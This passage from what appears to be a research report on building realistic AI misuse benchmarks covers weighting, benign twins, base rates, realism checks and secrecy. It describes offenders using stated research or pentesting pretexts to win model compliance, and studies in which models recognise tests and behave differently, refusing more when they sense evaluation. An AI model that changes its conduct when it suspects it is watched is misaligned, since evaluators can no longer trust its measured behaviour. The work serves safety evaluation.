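The stated purpose ranks first because it has the cleanest evidence and is easy to vary. Vocabulary ranks fifth, although triggering cues are the most obvious fault of the standard benchmarks, because most of the cues Golchin and Wetter highlight, such as the name of a crime, disappear once a tester writes a version with no purpose, and swapping the remaining words is a smaller change.

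Switching accounts or models ranks low only in a test of one model, and would rank near the top in a test of a company's monitoring. GNET describes a small group of fairly unskilled hackers who used both Claude and ChatGPT to steal Mexican government records while posing as penetration testers, people companies pay to attack their systems. A benchmark of undisguised requests to one model would miss both the pretext and the use of a second model.

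Timing comes last because a model usually can't detect it. The last question in the Florida State University log came three minutes before the shooting, but it would have looked the same a month earlier.

Testers can't study these features entirely one at a time, because the effect of one, such as language, can depend on how the request is phrased. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 1,235 harmful tasks in English and Korean. When experts had added role-play, disguises or emotional appeals to the requests, the models' average risk score was about 10 points lower in Korean. The study then cut each request down to a sentence or two that asked for the harmful content directly. The average difference in compliance between the languages was only 0.9 points, because differences between models offset each other. Five closed models complied 4.5 points less often in Korean,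 and five open-source models complied 6 points more often. A tester who used only the elaborate requests would have concluded that Korean made the open-source models safer.

Testing every combination quickly becomes expensive. Three purposes, three task sizes, two session lengths and four languages would give 72 versions of each request. A tester with less money could write each request once for each purpose and assign the other features at random. This would show roughly how much each feature matters on average, though it might miss combinations like the one in Korean.

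### Weighting the results

Once a tester has a compliance rate for each kind of request, the overall rate is the sum of each kind's share times its compliance rate:

overall compliance = s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + … + sₙcₙ,

where s is a share, c is a compliance rate and the shares add up to 1. In Tech Against Terrorism's first round, models complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful purpose and 42% of those that claimed a research purpose. If 90% of offenders' requests were of the first kind and 10% of the second, overall compliance would be 0.9 × 17% + 0.1 × 42%, or 19.5%. With a 20/80 mix it would be 37%. The models behave identically in both calculations.

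Both mixes leave out bare requests, for which the published totals allow a compliance rate anywhere from 25% to 70%.

| Harmful purpose | Research purpose | No purpose | Overall compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0% | 19.5% |
| 20% | 80% | 0% | 37% |
| 20% | 20% | 60% | 27–54% |
| 3% | 2% | 95% | 25–68% |

All of these shares are illustrative, and the compliance rates come from requests about terrorism, so the last two rows aren't estimates for fraud. They do show that it would help most to measure how often a model answers bare requests, which would remove most of the uncertainty in those rows. A tester can measure that, but nobody can soon find out whether bare requests make up 60% or 95% of what fraudsters send. Testers should still report both the shares and the overall result as ranges.

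The benchmark should test equal numbers of each kind of request, then weight the results by each kind's share of real requests. If pretexts made up 5% of real requests, a proportional test of 100 requests would contain only five, too few to tell a compliance rate of 17% from one of 42%. Weighting afterwards also lets anyone with better estimates of the shares recalculate the overall result. Yu and colleagues suggest either sampling requests in proportion to real use or publishing weighted figures beside the raw ones. The second option is safer while the shares are so uncertain.

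Weighting can matter a lot with real data. In published results, Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from early 2024, refused 83% of requests for sexual content and 85% of those about violence and extremism. In WildChat, 5.93% of queries were sexual and 0.79% were about violence or extremism. Multiplying each share by the percentage of requests the model didn't refuse suggests that it would give unwanted answers about sex to about one query in 100, and about violence or extremism to about one in 830. These shares count everyone who raised a subject, including people who meant no harm.

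A frequent failure can also do less damage than a rare one. Yu and colleagues therefore multiply failure rate, prevalence and severity to estimate expected harm. In their example, a platform with 1,000 daily users would face about $10,000 a year in liability for copyright violations. That assumes a typical court award of about $32,000. With the awards they give as plausible low and high values, $345 and $2.9 million, the estimate would be roughly $100 or $1 million. Severity is even harder to price for a stabbing or a romance scam, because there is no list of dollar values comparable to published copyright awards.

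A fixed severity scale can also fail to distinguish minor crimes from catastrophic ones. Lee and colleagues give the most dangerous details in a reply three times the weight of the least dangerous ones, but they apply the weights only within each request. A fully harmful reply about a minor crime therefore counts as much as one about a chemical weapon. Publishing separate scores for minor, serious and mass-casualty harms would be clearer.

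Every weighted score also depends on whose requests the shares describe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, recommends tying each claim to particular actors, targets, model versions and populations.

The information needed to set better proportions exists, but Rebecca Hersman, who has proposed an AI threat fusion centre, told the Washington Examiner that it is scattered across intelligence agencies, technology companies and independent researchers. *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) proposes a shared pipeline that would collect and check reports of terrorist misuse of AI, then send the findings back to companies and governments. If such a body counted how often requests state their purpose in each way, and recorded how it found each case, testers could correct for some of the selection bias.

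### Benign twins and base rates

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a set of harmful requests. Similarly, *Safety, or Just Capability?* reports that always answering "unsafe" beat five of the models on R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether AI agents have behaved safely. A misuse benchmark therefore needs benign twins of its harmful requests and a separate score for them.

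*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) pairs 500 harmful requests about weapons, political violence and crime with 500 benign ones. For each harmful request, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about what a dangerous reply would contain, and a panel of AI judges answers them. The risk score is the average percentage of "yes" answers. The over-refusal score is the percentage of benign requests the model refuses.

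| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 21.8 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 21.7 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.3 | 1.4 |

These models are old, but their results show why testers need both the risk score and the refusal rate for benign requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet looks safest on risk alone, but it refused more than a fifth of the benign requests. The o1 model had a somewhat higher risk score and refused about a quarter as many benign requests.

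The benign requests in *FORTRESS* are easier to recognise than ones that closely matched the harmful requests would be. In one pair, the harmful request is for a modern version of a famous robbery, including how the robbers defeat today's security systems, while the benign one asks only what happened in 1950. A model can tell these apart by what they ask for, which it couldn't do if a plumber and a fraudster asked for identical invoices. Knight and colleagues left out hacking, partly because its legitimate and harmful uses were so hard to separate. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that refusing such requests by topic alone is too crude.

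*RefusalBench* (Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic) uses three versions of each task instead of two. Each of its 47 bundles keeps the framing of a biology task the same and changes only the level of risk, from benign to borderline to dual-use (useful for both research and harm). The borderline version helps show the level of risk at which a model starts refusing.

Testers should also check the twins. For *Membrane* (2026), three of the researchers independently judged whether each of 100 benign requests would cause harm if answered, looked harmful, and might plausibly come from a user. All 100 seemed plausible, and none was rated harmful by a majority. But the average rating for looking harmful was only 1.23 out of 5, so these requests would rarely catch a model that overreacts to alarming words. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) uses several collections meant to catch this, including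 OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject, whose requests are innocent but look suspicious. A good benchmark needs such requests as well as harmful ones that look innocent.

Good scores on both the harmful and benign halves of *FORTRESS* can still mislead, because only a tiny share of real requests are harmful. Suppose that 100 in a million people who ask a question mean harm, and that a filter refuses 90% of them and 1% of everyone else. It refuses 90 offenders and 9,999 other people, so fewer than 1% of the people it refuses mean harm. On a benchmark with 500 harmful and 500 benign requests, the same filter would refuse 450 harmful requests and five benign ones, so about 99% of its refusals would be correct.

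The share of refusals that are correct is called precision. *PhreshPhish* (2025), which tests detectors of fraudulent websites, gives the general formula:

precision = R × r ÷ (R × r + F × (1 − r)),

where R is the share of offenders the filter stops, F is the share of other people it stops and r is the base rate. Small changes in F matter a lot when r is low. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which deals with defences against fraud, calculates precision for a base rate of one attack in 1,000. A defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly stops one innocent interaction in 1,000 has a precision of 47.4%. If it wrongly stopped one in 100, precision would fall to about 8%. Since testers rarely know the base rate, the paper recommends reporting precision over a plausible range.

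A filter with low precision can still be worth using. The first filter refuses 111 honest people for each offender it stops, which could be worthwhile for a question about making explosives but hardly for a request to translate a chat. When the requests are exact twins, a model that receives only the words can't refuse offenders at a higher rate than anyone else, so it would refuse 9,999 honest people for each offender.

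A company can improve these odds by looking at the rest of the account's activity, as in the scam-centre calculation. This is another reason to rank session length above vocabulary. A tester should also include innocent sessions, such as those of a real dating agency, to see whether the model or the monitoring system can distinguish them from scam sessions.

### Checking that the requests are realistic

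Blind sorting is a stricter check than asking experts whether a benchmark's requests look realistic, because the experts may all share the same wrong idea of how offenders write. An investigator sees two requests about the same kind of crime, one from a real case and one written by the tester, and picks the real one. Investigators who are right about half the time can't tell the difference, but if they are right 80% of the time, the tester can ask them what gave the tester's request away.

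*SWE-Together* (2026) used this method to check simulated users of coding agents. Four people judged pairs of sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, making 312 judgements in total. They mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time (95% interval: 40.5% to 51.6%), so they were not reliably better than guessing.

Software may detect differences that people miss. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) trained a simple classifier to separate real users from simulated ones in coding and writing conversations. Its accuracy ranged from about 95% to 99.6% across the 20 AI models that played the user. The two studies used different simulators, so their results don't contradict each other. A tester would be wise to run both checks.

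Comparing particular behaviours also helps, because some differences affect a misuse test more than others. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, studied how people in WildChat replied after a chatbot challenged or endorsed something they said. Real users pushed back in 20.5% of replies to a challenge and 8.2% of replies to an endorsement. One GPT-based simulator pushed back in 27.1% of replies in both cases. A simulated fraudster who argues regardless of what the model says would be a poor guide to what happens after a warning. Three other simulators came close to the real users, so testers have to check the one they use.

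Realistic wording is only a means of predicting how a model will respond to real offenders. To test prediction directly, the tester can divide real cases into two groups before the writers start, and show them only the first. The tester then sends the model the written requests and the real ones from the second group, and compares how often it complies with each set, for each kind of purpose. All messages from one offender, or from several who learned from the same trainer, must stay in the same group. Otherwise, the writers will have seen the style they are supposed to predict.

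There may be too few cases for a precise answer. With one request from each of 30 held-out cases, the margin of error for a compliance rate near 50% is about 18 percentage points. A sample that size could expose a benchmark that reports 5% when real requests succeed half the time, but not one that is off by ten points. Both checks also depend on the cases investigators have, so they can't show how undetected offenders write.

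A company can avoid much of the guesswork by reusing real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this approach at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations with an existing model, removed identifying details, cut off the last reply and had the new model write it instead. They counted how often the new model misbehaved and, after its release, compared that forecast with what happened.

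Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rates, but one kind of misbehaviour was 21 times as common as predicted. For GPT-5.4, the method was no more accurate overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's, though it was more accurate where rates had changed a lot. Rates often changed more over the months a model was in use than from one model to the next. Changes to the system's instructions may explain part of that, but testers should still record the date of the shares they use and update them.

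Outsiders can do something similar with WildChat. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat result is quite good for conversations from 2023 and 2024. But these forecasts covered misbehaviour across all users, and the method may not work for the few who mean harm.

### Models that recognise tests

Models are also less likely to identify realistic requests as tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own conversations as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the conversations from six groups of traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of those in which a model had rewritten the last reply. The tests were often recognizable from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions. None of the six groups was a standard set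 of harmful requests, so the figures may differ for AdvBench or HarmBench.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker recognition of tests in 37 open models. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, the best model scored 0.71 and people scored 0.82. On material that separated a conversation's format from its purpose, the best model scored only 0.62. Several models had mostly been recognising the format, which a tester can change.

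It is less clear how much recognition changes behaviour. Across 35 of these models, telling the model a grader would assess its reply cut average compliance with HarmBench requests from 18% to 13%, but telling it the situation was real cut compliance to 12%. Some models may therefore become more careful whenever a note makes the request seem important. The mention of safety seems to matter too. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, announcing a safety test raised refusals of harmful requests by 13.8 points, while a notice that the company logged replies to improve its service raised them by only 2.5.

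Other studies also conflict on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one in which models behaved much the same whether or not they wrote about being tested, and another in which awareness of being tested made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on *FORTRESS*. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that such awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. A tester can't settle the question for all models, but can report how often the model recognised the benchmark and whether it refused more often when it did.

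### Privacy, secrecy and the risk of teaching offenders

The most realistic requests come from real people, and they can contain victims' words. A scammer who asks for a translation of a victim's message gives the company that message, which may include the victim's name and savings. Names are easy to remove, but a small town or an unusual job can still identify a person. Rewriting those details protects people better but makes the request less authentic, so the tester should repeat the blind sorting afterwards.

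Privacy rules also affect who is in the data. Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to use them to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, the programming interface and anything with an attached file. These limits are sensible, but a careful offender might well choose a temporary chat, and the Date Bait scammers used the programming interface. Offenders could be more common in the excluded conversations than in the ones studied.

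Publishing a realistic benchmark could also teach offenders which requests work. They would learn little from seeing that a chatbot will translate a greeting, but a list of successful pretexts would help someone whom a model had just refused. Testers can publish the design, the compliance rates for each type of request and some harmless examples, and share the successful pretexts only with the companies that need to fix the models.

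Secrecy also keeps the requests out of training data. Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard uses 1,010 harmful requests, of which only 500 are public. OpenAI's o1 had a risk score of 21.7 on the public requests and 19.4 on the full set, and DeepSeek R1 scored 78.1 and 74.4. Both models came out before the benchmark and couldn't have learned from it, so their lower scores on the full set probably mean the private requests are slightly easier to handle safely. Newer models can be compared with this baseline. If one does much better on the public requests than on the private ones, it may have seen the public ones in training.

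Even a leaked description of a test can distort its results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites research in which models scored as safer after being trained on invented documents about how safety tests work, though they never mentioned being tested. But if testers kept the whole design secret, outsiders couldn't judge the results. Heath recommends both public and private evaluations of terrorist misuse. The private evaluations also need new requests from time to time, because a company that runs them on every version of a model could gradually tune the model to pass.

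### Does only the worst case matter?

For weapons that could kill thousands, the worst case is largely what matters, so a benchmark gains little from matching the proportions of features in real requests. An attacker needs just one answer, and a wording that works can spread to thousands of other people. A company shouldn't release a model that gives an expert working instructions for such a weapon, even if most offenders would never find the right question.

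Fraud is different, because the damage grows with the number of scammers who get help. A worst-case test would give two models the same result if an expert could get help with a scam from either one within a day. But if 10,000 ordinary scammers each sent one request, a model that answered 5% of them would help 500 scammers, while one that answered 60% would help 6,000.

A model that withstands experts won't necessarily withstand everyone else. Experts usually try to get content that the model refuses, so they have little reason to test requests that it answers freely, such as a scam centre's translation requests. The expert-written requests in *ROK-FORTRESS* were also a misleading guide to how the open-source models would treat a direct request in Korean.

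Difficult requests can also be poor predictors of ordinary use. Williams and colleagues compared forecasts based on ordinary conversations with forecasts based on OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of some forbidden content later rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Forecasts from ordinary conversations got the direction right in 12 of these cases, and forecasts from the difficult requests in seven, about as many as guessing would.

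Ordinary conversations are nearly useless for finding very rare failures. If a model makes a catastrophic mistake once in ten million conversations, a random sample of one million has less than a 10% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately sampling more of the risky conversations, then weighting the results to correct for this. For the gravest harms, testers also need experts who keep trying, and they should report those experts' results separately from any weighted average.
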